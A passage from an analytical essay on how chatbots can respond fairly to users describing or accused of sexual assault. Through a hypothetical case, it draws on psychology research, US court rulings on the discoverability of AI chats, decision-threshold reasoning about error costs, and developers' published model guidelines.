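The prompt had encouraged this by telling the model to use the delay and the lack of injuries against the accuser, and to propose ten facts that were not legally decisive but might sway a judge. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos acknowledge this, but reply that the instructions were the same for all three groups and so can't explain the differences between them. That is right, but they had refined the prompt repeatedly to make bias visible, so the differences may be smaller in ordinary use. The word "transgender" may also have led the model to treat gender identity as relevant to the case, which they suggest testing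 by describing another accuser as a "cis woman". They used one model, English prompts and one country's law.

Some of their criticism goes too far. They call behaviour after the event legally irrelevant to consent, but a message about the night can be evidence of what happened. They also say the model completely ignored expert scientific evidence, although nearly all its replies listed toxicology among the facts still to establish.

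GPT-5 had no evidence for any of these motives. If Colin asks why Ruth would lie, a similar list of motives could persuade him that one is true. The chatbot can answer that it can't know, and that he should give the investigator any specific evidence he has.

### A defence with and without rape myths

Suppose that Ruth writes in her complaint that she has not contacted Colin since that night, but he has a text from her, sent the next morning, saying that she had a lovely time. A legitimate defence, if it matches what he remembers, could read:

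> I deny the allegation. Ruth and I had sex, and I believed throughout that she wanted to. I did not hear her tell me to stop. She writes that she has not contacted me since, but she sent me the attached message the next morning. Please read our whole exchange and ask her about it.

A defence built on rape myths could read:

> Ruth came to my flat after drinking with me and kissing me. A woman who had really been raped would have fought back and called the police that night. She probably regretted it the next day and worried about what people at work would think.

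The first paragraph addresses the dispute and points to something the investigator can check. Ruth may have an explanation for it, which the investigator can judge. The second paragraph relies on a belief about how women behave and on a motive for which Colin has no evidence. It would fit many other complaints if the names were changed. Colin can still raise Ruth's drinking if it affects her memory of the night.

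### When a denial looks like an attack

The second paragraph also resembles the pattern psychologists call DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". Freyd's *What is DARVO?* describes a perpetrator who denies the behaviour, attacks the person who confronts him and claims to be the real victim. The man in the stalking suit against OpenAI allegedly used chatbot reports in much this way.

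*The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies* (2023) describes an experiment in which 230 undergraduates read about a fictional sexual assault. When the perpetrator used DARVO (denying the assault, attacking the victim and claiming to be the real victim), readers found him less abusive, less responsible and more believable. They also found the victim more abusive and less believable, and were more willing to punish her.

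DARVO had a modest effect, accounting for about 9% of the variation in how abusive each person seemed, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment. It accounted for 8% of the variation in how believable the victim seemed but only 3% for the perpetrator, so the tactic may work more by discrediting the victim than by making the perpetrator convincing. Insincere apologies made little difference.

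The experiment measured how DARVO affects observers, not whether it indicates guilt. An innocent man would also deny the accusation, dispute the accuser's word and feel wronged. Freyd defines DARVO as a response by perpetrators, so anyone who applies the term to Colin has already decided that he is one.

Anger is just as misleading. *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly 5,000 online participants and 136 professionals, such as fraud investigators and auditors, treated an angry reply to an accusation as a sign of guilt. But in the paper's tests, people were angrier when the accusation was false. People who stayed silent seemed at least as guilty as those who replied angrily.

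An accused man's anger does not prove that he is innocent. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers caution that an accused person's belief in his own innocence may be wrong. If Colin misread Ruth's silence as consent, he could be furious and still have done what she describes.

A chatbot therefore shouldn't judge Colin by his tone, or tell Ruth that his denial is "classic DARVO". It can help them both without deciding who the victim is. If Ruth pastes in his reply, the chatbot can say that he disputes her account, that this doesn't prove her wrong and that she doesn't have to answer him. If Colin's draft calls her a liar who is ruining his life, it can suggest that he keep the denial and the evidence and drop the insults.

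### The chat may become evidence

In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets people withhold confidential conversations with their lawyers from prosecutors and opponents. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that the privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with a chatbot (Rakoff, 2026).

Bradley Heppner, an executive, pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Anthropic's Claude to work out what he might argue. FBI agents seized about 31 of the resulting documents when they searched his home. He argued that he had included information from his lawyers, had written the documents to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the documents with them.

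Rakoff replied that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. He also gave up any privilege in the information his lawyers had given him when he typed it into Claude. Rakoff left open whether the answer might differ if a lawyer directs the client to use the chatbot.

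Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a legal case. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that it did not cover these documents because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them and they did not record the lawyers' strategy.

Judges in civil cases have read the doctrine more generously. On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of ChatGPT. The judge held that the federal civil rules protect material that a party prepares herself. She would lose this protection if she disclosed the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, but he considered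 chatbots "tools, not persons", so using ChatGPT did not forfeit it.

Others followed:

- In March, a Colorado judge distinguished Heppner's case in *Morgan v. V2X*, as Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* explains. Heppner faced criminal charges and had lawyers, while the plaintiff before her was acting as his own advocate.
- In June, a Texas judge openly disagreed with Rakoff and protected a businessman's AI chats under the state's rules. According to National Law Review's *Texas Judge Suggests Non-Lawyer AI ‘Chats’ May Be Protected Attorney Work Product*, he still ordered the plaintiff to hand over any discovery material it had shared with the tool.
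- Also in June, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, as The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes.

These rulings may not protect Colin. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026), a law firm's review from late October, points out that the protective decisions came from trial-level judges in civil cases and concerned work product, not privilege. Colin may face a criminal investigation. Nobody has sued him yet, so a court also might not accept that he was writing to prepare for litigation. None of these decisions binds an English court, and in *R v FGD* the judges read the complainant's AI documents in full.

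Prosecutors already use people's conversations with chatbots. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* reports that The Washington Post found such conversations in 12 US civil and criminal cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). In one case, a Missouri man who later pleaded guilty had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell that he was responsible for damage to 17 cars. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them.

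Deleting the chat could make things worse. According to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a legal duty to preserve evidence in a US case also covers relevant AI conversations. A chatbot shouldn't tell Colin to delete anything, or suggest a temporary chat as a way to leave no trace.

The chatbot should warn Colin about privacy before it asks for details, because a later warning would come after he has already shared them. He can write his account for a lawyer, outside the chat. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had shared his with Claude first. Ruth needs the same warning, but Colin has more reason for caution because his words could help convict him.

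### At work and at university

Colin's employer only has to decide whether he broke its rules. If it dismisses him and he challenges the dismissal in a British employment tribunal, the tribunal will normally ask whether the employer genuinely believed he was guilty of misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated properly. The tribunal could therefore find the dismissal fair even if he didn't do what he was accused of.

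To prepare, Colin should find out whether he is going to a fact-finding meeting or a disciplinary hearing. In Great Britain, workers have a legal right to bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary hearing. They generally don't have that right at a fact-finding meeting, but many employers allow it. He can ask for the allegation in writing, the policy it falls under, and the evidence, with time to read it. He can also name witnesses and ask how to appeal.

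Colin may not get everything he asks for. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the company withhold the reports of two internal investigations, after the judge read them privately and decided the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation. Warner did receive the names of the people the investigators had interviewed, and could have questioned them under oath. Colin can likewise ask who has given evidence, but he should put his questions to the investigator and not approach witnesses himself.

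The police may become involved later, and what Colin tells his employer could reach them, so he should speak to a solicitor before giving a detailed account at work. If the police question him in England, he can get free legal advice at the station. A chatbot shouldn't repeat the American advice to say nothing, because an English court may hold his silence against him if he later relies on a fact he left out when questioned.

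If Colin and Ruth were students at an American college, the procedure would look more like a trial. Federal rules from 2020 require colleges to presume that an accused student is not responsible until they reach a decision. The rules also require a live hearing where each student's adviser, never the student, questions the other side. The college must provide a free adviser to a student who has none. A chatbot can explain this, but it needs the country and the institution first, because rules change and a confident answer about the wrong procedure could make Colin miss a deadline.

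### If he says that he did it

Suppose Colin writes, "She did say stop, but I thought she'd come round." The chatbot should tell him plainly that this was seriously wrong. Sycophancy could make a model too lenient with him, and the bias against men that Si and colleagues found could make it too harsh. But the tests of both mostly covered everyday wrongs, so we can't infer from them how a model would answer this message.

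Colin still needs a solicitor, and the chatbot should still help if he is suicidal. It should advise him not to contact Ruth, even to apologise, because she may not want to hear from him and could take it as pressure. He can ask his solicitor how to admit what he did. If he suggests that he might go to Ruth's home or do the same to someone else, the chatbot should put protecting the person at risk before helping him prepare for the meeting.

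The user's admission limits what the chatbot can write for him. It can explain the hearing and his right to advice, but it shouldn't draft a denial, even if he tells it to forget what he said earlier. If he says he was only describing what Ruth alleges, the chatbot can accept that it may have misunderstood, but it should leave the statement to him and his lawyer.

### What to do for Colin before the meeting

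If Colin says only that the sex was consensual, the chatbot should:

- ask which country he is in, when the meeting is, whether the police have contacted him and whether anyone has told him to stay away from Ruth
- ask how he is coping, and follow up if he sounds desperate
- explain the procedure, and help him write to human resources for the allegation, the policy and more time
- suggest that he keep every message from that night and afterwards, including those that look bad for him
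- help him put his own statement in order and correct its spelling, without adding facts or making his memory sound more certain
- point out any argument in his draft that depends on a rape myth, and ask what evidence he has instead
- refuse to write to Ruth, search her social media for material to embarrass her, alter or delete evidence, or script his answers
- decline to say whether Ruth is lying or whether he will win.

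Its first reply could be:

> This must be frightening, and I can help you prepare. I'd hold off on describing that night in detail here for now, because this chat may not stay private if there is an investigation. I'd suggest speaking to a solicitor before the meeting, and to your union if you have one. I'd also suggest keeping all your messages and not contacting Ruth about this, even through a friend. Which country are you in, when is the meeting, and have the police been in touch? How are you coping?

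## Which mistake is worse, and does the number of users change the answer?

The chatbot's replies to Ruth and Colin don't say who is telling the truth. Holding back does harm if Ruth's account is accurate, and declaring Colin guilty does harm if it isn't. How sure a speaker should be before acting on an allegation depends on how those two harms compare.

### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". He was urging caution about using circumstantial evidence to convict people of serious crimes, many of which were punishable only by death. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) recounts how the US Supreme Court used the principle in 1895 to explain the presumption of innocence, and again in 1970 to require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

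The exact number ten matters little. Alexander Volokh collects rival figures in *n Guilty Men* (1997), including the basketball coach George Raveling's figure of four. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, treats the ratio as shorthand for a principle about punishment: the state should accept more wrong acquittals to have fewer wrong convictions, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

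Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, doubts the principle. He argues that the death penalty explains why the principle became prominent but can't justify it now, and that comparing the two errors case by case ignores how the rule affects the whole system. He thinks it helps innocent defendants less than people assume and could even leave them worse off. For example, if everyone knows that courts acquit many guilty people, an acquittal may do less to clear Colin's name.

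Both sides of that dispute are talking about criminal punishment. A chatbot can't imprison anyone, so it has no reason to adopt the ten-to-one ratio, but it can use the same method of comparing the harm each mistake does.

### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the probability above which it is right to act, given the costs of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the allegation is true, *C*₁ the cost of acting on a false allegation, and *C*₂ the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting goes wrong only if the allegation is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁. Doing nothing goes wrong only if the allegation is true, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*₂. Acting is better when *p* × *C*₂ is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

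*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If acting wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, the probability threshold for acting is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is roughly the civil standard of proof.

The law professor John Kaplan (not the judge in the Carroll case) published a version of this formula in 1968. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a possible reason why it produces different answers in civil and criminal courts. A civil court has to leave a loss with one party or the other, so a mistake does about the same harm either way, whereas a criminal court can choose to punish nobody.

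Kaplan's critics objected that he counted only the harm from mistakes, although a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, replies that both do perfect justice, so neither does any harm. Even if the critics are right, the formula still works as long as *C*₁ measures how much worse it is to act than not to act when the allegation is false, and *C*₂ measures how much worse it is not to act than to act when the allegation is true.

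Günther would raise the threshold as the punishment gets harsher, because a wrongly convicted person then suffers more, but he treats the harm of a wrong acquittal as fixed. The MIT notes raise the question of whether acquitting a guilty person also does more harm when the crime is worse. If a graver allegation doubles both harms, the threshold stays the same. The gravity of rape alone therefore does not justify demanding more or less proof from Ruth.

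A 91% threshold for conviction doesn't guarantee that ten guilty people go free for every innocent person convicted. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio of mistakes also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell who is guilty. Suppose 1,000 people stand trial, and the evidence correctly puts the probability of guilt at 95% for 960 of them and at 50% for the other 40. Juries using a 91% threshold convict all 960, including 48 innocent people, and acquit the other 40, including 20 guilty people. That is more than twice as many wrongful convictions as wrongful acquittals.

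### A different threshold for each act

The formula gives a threshold for an act, and Ruth's message invites several. The cost ratios below are invented.

| What the chatbot might do | Cost if the allegation is false | Cost of not doing it if the allegation is true | *C*₁ : *C*₂ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer Ruth support | Some misplaced sympathy | She copes alone and may tell nobody else | 1 : 50 | 2% |
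| Explain how to report | An innocent man may face an inquiry, where he can answer | She may lose evidence or miss a deadline | 1 : 10 | 9% |
| Advise her to keep her distance from Colin | Some awkwardness at work | She may end up alone with him again | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Call Colin guilty | He may lose his reputation or his job | She goes without a verdict that others can still reach | 20 : 1 | 95% |

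Other people would choose other numbers, but it is hard to find sensible ones that reverse the order. If the allegation were 85% likely to be true, the chatbot should do the first three things and not the fourth. It can support Ruth fully without declaring Colin guilty, and it needn't estimate the probability first, because almost any account is more than 2% likely to be true. Even someone who has made up an assault may need help, as the Dutch woman who was afraid of her father did.

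The third row covers only Ruth's own movements. Telling the whole office to avoid Colin would cause him much of the same harm as calling him guilty, so it needs a similar threshold.

The ratio in the last row is higher than Blackstone's because the chatbot's silence does less harm than an acquittal. An acquittal ends a prosecution, but if a chatbot declines to judge Colin, people who can hear him can still decide. The formula compares acting now with never acting, but here someone else can act later.

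A chatbot that has read two paragraphs can't tell whether an allegation is 85% or 97% likely to be true, so even a very persuasive message doesn't show that the probability is above 95%. Passing that threshold is necessary for blaming someone, but Gardiner's theatre example suggests that a high probability isn't always enough.

Many people already require less proof for consequences other than punishment. In July 2026, 61% of Americans thought a political candidate accused of sexual assault by multiple women should drop out unless the candidate could disprove the accusations, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say candidates accused of sexual assault should drop out* (2026). The same share thought candidates are sometimes or often unfairly accused. Multiple accusers also make an allegation more probable, so a lower standard of proof may only partly explain the first result.

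### Does support amount to a verdict?

One objection is that Ruth won't notice these distinctions. If a chatbot comforts her and helps her report Colin, she and anyone she shows the chat to may conclude that it thinks he raped her.

The objection is right about some sentences. "I'm so sorry he did that to you" states that he did it, while "I'm sorry you're going through this" does not. Whether support conveys a verdict also depends on who else would have received it. A chatbot with a 2% threshold supports almost everyone who reports harm. Ruth would get the same support whether her account was true or false, so the support is not evidence against Colin.

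This reply works only if the chatbot is consistent. If it is warm to users whose stories convince it and cool to the rest, its warmth does become a verdict. The chatbot also has to offer Colin support when he is distressed.

Ruth may not know any of this, so the chatbot should tell her if she asks, or if she wants to use the chat as proof. People can believe an allegation without thinking it has been proved. In Lancaster University's *Jury Decision Making* (2025), many mock jurors said they believed the complainant but didn't have enough evidence to be sure of guilt. Ruth may find that distinction harder to make, because she isn't acting as a juror and is writing two days after the party.

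### What each mistake costs

Disbelief can silence people. In *Being Silenced* (2006), the psychologist Courtney Ahrens analysed the accounts of eight rape survivors who had told someone and then stopped talking about it. Bad reactions from professionals made them doubt that telling anyone would help, and bad reactions from friends and family reinforced their self-blame. Reactions from either group could also leave them unsure whether what happened was rape. Disbelief can also harm other people. After police in Lynnwood disbelieved Marie, her attacker went on to rape other women.

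False accusations can also ruin lives. *The Impact of Being Wrongly Accused of Abuse in Occupations of Trust* (2016), by Carolyn Hoyle, Naomi-Ellen Speechley and Ros Burnett, draws on interviews with 30 people who said they had been wrongly accused of abuse in jobs such as teaching and care work. The interviewees described lost careers, isolation and depression, and some had thought about suicide. In March 2023 an English court jailed Eleanor Williams for eight and a half years after she falsely accused several men of rape. Three of the men told the court that they had tried to kill themselves.

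These studies and cases show how bad each harm can get, but not how often it gets that bad. The interviews cover people who were willing to describe a bad experience, and the research Gardiner cites on accused US students was less bleak. Nobody has measured the two harms on a common scale, so how much each one counts in the formula remains a judgement.

One argument is that the two errors are the same, because convicting the wrong man leaves the guilty one free. Garrett and Mitchell note that DNA tests identified the real culprit in 45% of 250 exonerations. The argument applies to cases like Marie's, in which a stranger committed the crime, but not to Colin's, because if he didn't rape Ruth, nobody did.

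### Which error does the public think is worse?

Which mistake people consider worse depends heavily on the question they are asked. The table compares the US General Social Survey, as Garrett and Mitchell report it, with their own surveys of more than 12,000 Americans and with YouGov's *Sexual Assault* (2026), a May poll of 1,110 people.

| Survey | Question | Harm to the innocent | Guilty going free | Equal |
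|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 1985–2016 | Which is worse, "to convict an innocent person, or to let a guilty person go free"? | 74% | 26% | Not offered |
| Garrett and Mitchell | Which error at trial "causes more harm to society"? | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| YouGov | Which is the bigger problem, false accusations of sexual assault or assaults that go unpunished? | 9% | 34% | 51% |

The majority who agree with Blackstone that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free disappears when people can answer that the two errors are equally bad. Some people in the General Social Survey had already refused to choose between them. Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt (2017), in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, suggest that these people may have thought the errors equally bad, or that the answer depends on the crime.

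Some people may also answer "equal" to avoid a hard choice, so Garrett and Mitchell tried other measures. They asked people to divide 100 mistaken verdicts between wrong convictions and wrong acquittals. The average answer was 39 wrong convictions and 61 wrong acquittals, and the most common was 50 of each. Blackstone's ratio would give 9 and 91. People were willing to pay an average of $69.49 more in yearly taxes to reduce wrong convictions than to reduce wrong acquittals, but most would pay the same for both or nothing at all.

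An experiment by Stanton Hudja and colleagues favours Blackstone more clearly. Participants divided a fixed number of points between preventing each error, without hearing about any legal standard. Most put more into preventing wrongful convictions, according to ELS Blog's *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025). Together, the studies suggest that the public leans towards protecting the innocent, but by much less than ten to one.

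These attitudes affect verdicts. In one mock-jury study that Garrett and Mitchell describe, participants saw the same evidence, and 58% of those most worried about wrong acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those most worried about wrong convictions. Reminding people of the principle may not help. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes a burglary case in which a defence lawyer quoted Blackstone to mock jurors, which has so far had no effect on those inclined to convict.

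The YouGov question doesn't measure how much harm a single error does. Someone may think that one false accusation does more harm than one unpunished assault, but that unpunished assaults are the bigger problem because they are far more common. Answers also differed by party. Among Democrats, 49% chose unpunished assaults and 3% chose false accusations, compared with 22% and 14% of Republicans. An earlier Pew Research Center poll has the same limitation. In that poll, 50% of Americans called men getting away with sexual harassment or assault a major problem, and 46% said the same of women not being believed (Fortune, 2018).

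In a 2023 YouGov poll, 61% of Britons said that falsely accusing someone of rape is as serious as rape, and 14% said it is more serious. But 57% wanted a prison sentence of at least ten years for rape, and only 16% wanted one that long for a false accusation. Both wrongs in the poll are deliberate, whereas a listener who wrongly believes or doubts Ruth may be acting in good faith.

People's answers also depend on whom the mistake would affect. *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (American Judges Association, 2015) presents a study by Nicholas Scurich in which most people called wrongful convictions worse, but more than a quarter switched when the consequences would fall on them. Ruth and Colin would probably choose very different ratios, so a chatbot that took its ratio from the user would be sycophantic in a new way. A developer also can't simply adopt the public's most common answer,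 that the two mistakes are equally bad, because a model could then call Colin guilty at 51%, which few of the people who answered "equal" can have had in mind.

### A million conversations

Suppose that a million people each describe a different allegation and ask whether the person they name is guilty. 900,000 of the allegations are true, but the model can't distinguish them from the false ones. Suppose also that wrongly calling someone guilty does ten units of harm and failing to confirm a true allegation does one. Always answering "guilty" would wrong 100,000 people and do 1,000,000 units of harm, while never giving a verdict would leave 900,000 true allegations unconfirmed and do 900,000 units.

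Silence does slightly less expected harm than a verdict across many conversations, as it does in a single one, where the expected harms are 0.9 for silence and 1 for a verdict. If 95% of the allegations were true, a verdict would do less harm in both cases. The number of conversations multiplies both harms equally, so it doesn't change how likely an allegation must be to be true before a verdict is the better choice.

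A large number of users does make small faults matter. If a change in training made the model call 2% of falsely accused people guilty instead of 1%, it would wrong another 1,000 people. A friend with the same fault may hear only a few such accounts in a lifetime and never wrong anyone. Small faults also matter for victim-blaming. If the model asked one in a hundred of the truthful users why she went to his flat, 9,000 people would read that question.

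When a model has many users, its developer's choice also becomes something like legislation. The US Supreme Court has held that courts must set a standard of proof in advance for cases in general, not adjust it for each one. Training a model similarly sets a rule for people the developer will never meet. Users can learn that rule and exploit it. If telling a story a certain way reliably gets the model to declare someone guilty, people who want to use that declaration against someone will tell it that way, and a smaller share of the accounts in those requests will be true.

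### When everyone asks the same model

So far each user has asked about a different person. When many users ask one model about the same person, the number of wrong answers can vary much more. Suppose 1,000 people want to know whether an innocent actor is guilty, and each consults a separate adviser who has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes. About 100 people will get the wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all consult one model that has the same error rate and gives everybody the same answer, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are told he is guilty.

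Real chatbots vary their answers, so the correlation is imperfect. For *n* users and a correlation *r* between any two answers, the variance in the number of wrong answers grows by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*.

With 1,000 users and a correlation of only 0.1 between errors, the variance is about 100 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, and the typical deviation from the average rises from 9.5 people to 95. The true correlation may be higher, since the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested usually gave the same verdict when they judged a post again.

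*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that employers who all switch to one algorithm can make worse hiring choices overall, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) examines the risk that the same people get a bad result everywhere, and finds that this is more likely when systems are trained on the same data. Neither paper is about allegations, but the danger for Colin is similar. If five employers judge him independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that he is a rapist, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on one model that has the same error rate and gives each of them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10.

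Shared errors can also look like corroboration. Colin's manager, a human resources officer and Ruth's friend might each ask the same chatbot and be told that her complaint is credible. They may think they have three independent opinions when they have only one. The same would be true if the chatbot told all three that her complaint sounded doubtful, and Ruth would then be seeking help from people who had already heard it doubted.

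If a chatbot's answers about a public figure lean the same way for every user, they could shift public opinion. YouGov's May poll asked whether sexual assault allegations against various famous people were true. For 11 of the 25 people in the published results, more than half of respondents weren't sure. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about one of those 11, 600,000 of them are unsure, and its wording persuades one in twenty of the unsure that the allegations are true. That would move 30,000 people in the same direction. If they had relied on different friends and newspapers instead, the biases of those sources would partly cancel out. But a chatbot's accurate answers reach just as many people. In the same poll, 47% were unsure about the boxer Mike Tyson, whom a jury convicted of rape in 1992, and a chatbot could tell them about the verdict.

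When many errors affect the same person, the number of users can therefore change the thresholds, because each mistake may do more damage than it would alone. If this tripled the harm of wrongly calling Colin guilty, the threshold in the table for doing so would rise from 95% to 98%. If it tripled the harm of leaving Ruth without support, the threshold for supporting her would fall from 2% to below 1%. Having more users would then strengthen the case for supporting Ruth and the case against declaring Colin guilty.

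A million conversations about other people give a chatbot no evidence about what happened in Colin's flat. A mistake about Ruth or Colin is just as serious even if the chatbot was right about everyone else.

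## What do AI developers ask of their models, and what would a fair answer look like?

Some developers publish the principles they train their models to follow in every conversation. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, for the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and last updated it on 29 October 2026. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published anything as detailed. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec seems to have a rule specifically for contested allegations, but several of their general rules apply to Ruth's message.

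### Rules that apply to an accusation

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to find the best reply for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people send Ruth's message. Most are probably describing something that happened to them, but a few may be lying or mistaken, and one may be an accused man checking how a complaint will sound. Comforting all of them and telling them where to find a doctor would do almost no harm, whereas calling 1,000 named men rapists would wrong some of them. Anthropic adds that Claude can word a refusal so it doesn't insult the many users who mean no harm. In Ruth's case, Claude would decline to judge Colin and avoid hinting that she made it up.

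Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to make defamatory claims about real people. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) cited inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of a mistake that is less harmful if the model expresses uncertainty. Both rules clearly forbid an invented conviction. They are less helpful with "Colin raped you", which is defamatory only if it is false, because the chatbot doesn't know whether it is.

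OpenAI treats objectivity as one of its firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT they are a convinced Democrat, and who should still get both sides' arguments when asking about a Supreme Court decision. By the same reasoning, a volunteer at a rape crisis centre and a man who says his ex-wife falsely accused him should get the same answer about an allegation against a film star.

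OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 revision on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did he rape her?" contains such a premise if the case is undecided.

The October update also covers privacy. In one of OpenAI's examples, reported by Clubic, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention only dietary restrictions. If Ruth asks for an email saying she will miss Monday's meeting with Colin, the chatbot should likewise leave out the reason.

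Anthropic gives an example of a distressed user that looks similar to Ruth's first question. Someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight makes things clearer and that their grief shows how much they cared. A model that gave Ruth the same answer would blame her, because telling her that hindsight is clearer implies that she should have seen it coming.

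### Where the rules conflict

Anthropic wants Claude to convey as much confidence as it has, and condemns deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice". It also lets Claude keep its opinions to itself. A model that leans towards Ruth's account therefore has a reason to say so, but is allowed not to. It can respect both rules by saying openly that it won't estimate how likely the accused is to be guilty. Claiming to have no view may be dishonest.

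Role-play is harder. Ruth might ask the chatbot to answer as her best friend, and the honesty rules would let it play a friend who calls Colin a rapist. Anthropic doesn't count a statement as a lie if both speakers know it is a performance, and OpenAI lets users ask for a perspective. But Ruth may take the answer as sincere, or show it to someone who doesn't know she asked for role-play. The limit therefore has to come from the rules on harm to others, in this case Colin. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

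Companies that build products on Claude can also switch off balanced perspectives, for example to let users practise debating. A survivors' charity might reasonably do this so that its chatbot never argues Colin's case to Ruth, but that would not permit the chatbot to declare him guilty.

More examples would help to settle such conflicts. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An allegation with only one account available would be a better test.

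### What survivor services need from a chatbot

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Twenty-six described purpose-built chatbots that record incidents, help with reporting and connect people to services such as counselling. Chatbots used for these tasks seldom have to say whether anyone is guilty.

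The review also reports design advice from Butterby and Lombard (2025), who want chatbots to use empathic, welcoming and non-judgmental language, recognize immediate danger quickly and keep data secure. They also warn that an abuser may be able to read the victim's phone. The developers' rules on care and privacy are much more general. Anthropic requires Claude to give basic safety information when a life is at risk, but a user who lives with the man she describes also needs to know that he might find the conversation.

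The advice, as Marcantonio and colleagues relay it, doesn't cover the accused person. That makes sense for a support service, because someone else will hear his side. A general chatbot may be talking to him the next day, so it needs to follow the survivor guidance and also limit what it says about him.

The review found that general-purpose models appeared to answer questions about this violence accurately and consistently, but the later test on technology-facilitated abuse found poor answers. The results may differ because the review covered only studies published up to January 2025, or because the two used different questions and standards. An answer can also be accurate and still blame the person who asked.

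### "Was it my fault? Is he a rapist?"

Suppose Ruth's whole message reads: "I went back to Colin's flat after our office party on Friday. We'd both been drinking and we kissed. Then I told him to stop and I froze, and he had sex with me anyway. Was it my fault? Is he a rapist?" The left-hand column of each table below is a complete reply. This one overcorrects:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "I believe every word, and it wasn't your fault." | Ruth needs to hear that it wasn't her fault. But the chatbot can't be certain of every word, and someone who had invented the story would get the same assurance. |
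| "Colin is a rapist." | This convicts a man the chatbot has never heard from. |
| "He got you drunk so that you couldn't fight back." | Ruth said only that they had both been drinking. She may later remember this plan as something she noticed herself. |
| "You have to report him today, or he'll do it to someone else." | The decision is hers. The sentence also makes her responsible for his next victim, which is a new way of blaming her. |

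This one undercorrects:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you had an upsetting night." | The phrase hides what she described, which is sex after she said stop. |
| "Signals easily get mixed when people have been drinking, especially after a kiss." | The chatbot offers Colin a defence he hasn't given. It ignores the word "stop" and treats the kiss as consent to more. |
| "I can't take sides, so I can't say whose fault it was." | This sounds neutral, but her question has an answer. |
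| "You could ask him how he remembers it." | She might end up alone with him, and his version could get mixed up with her own memory. |
| "Next time, try to agree on limits before you go back to someone's flat." | She says she did set a limit. The advice implies that she caused what happened. |

A fair reply could be:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you're going through this." | It responds to how she feels and makes no claim about Colin. |
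| "No, what you describe wasn't your fault." | She gets a straight answer to her first question, and it stays tied to her account. |
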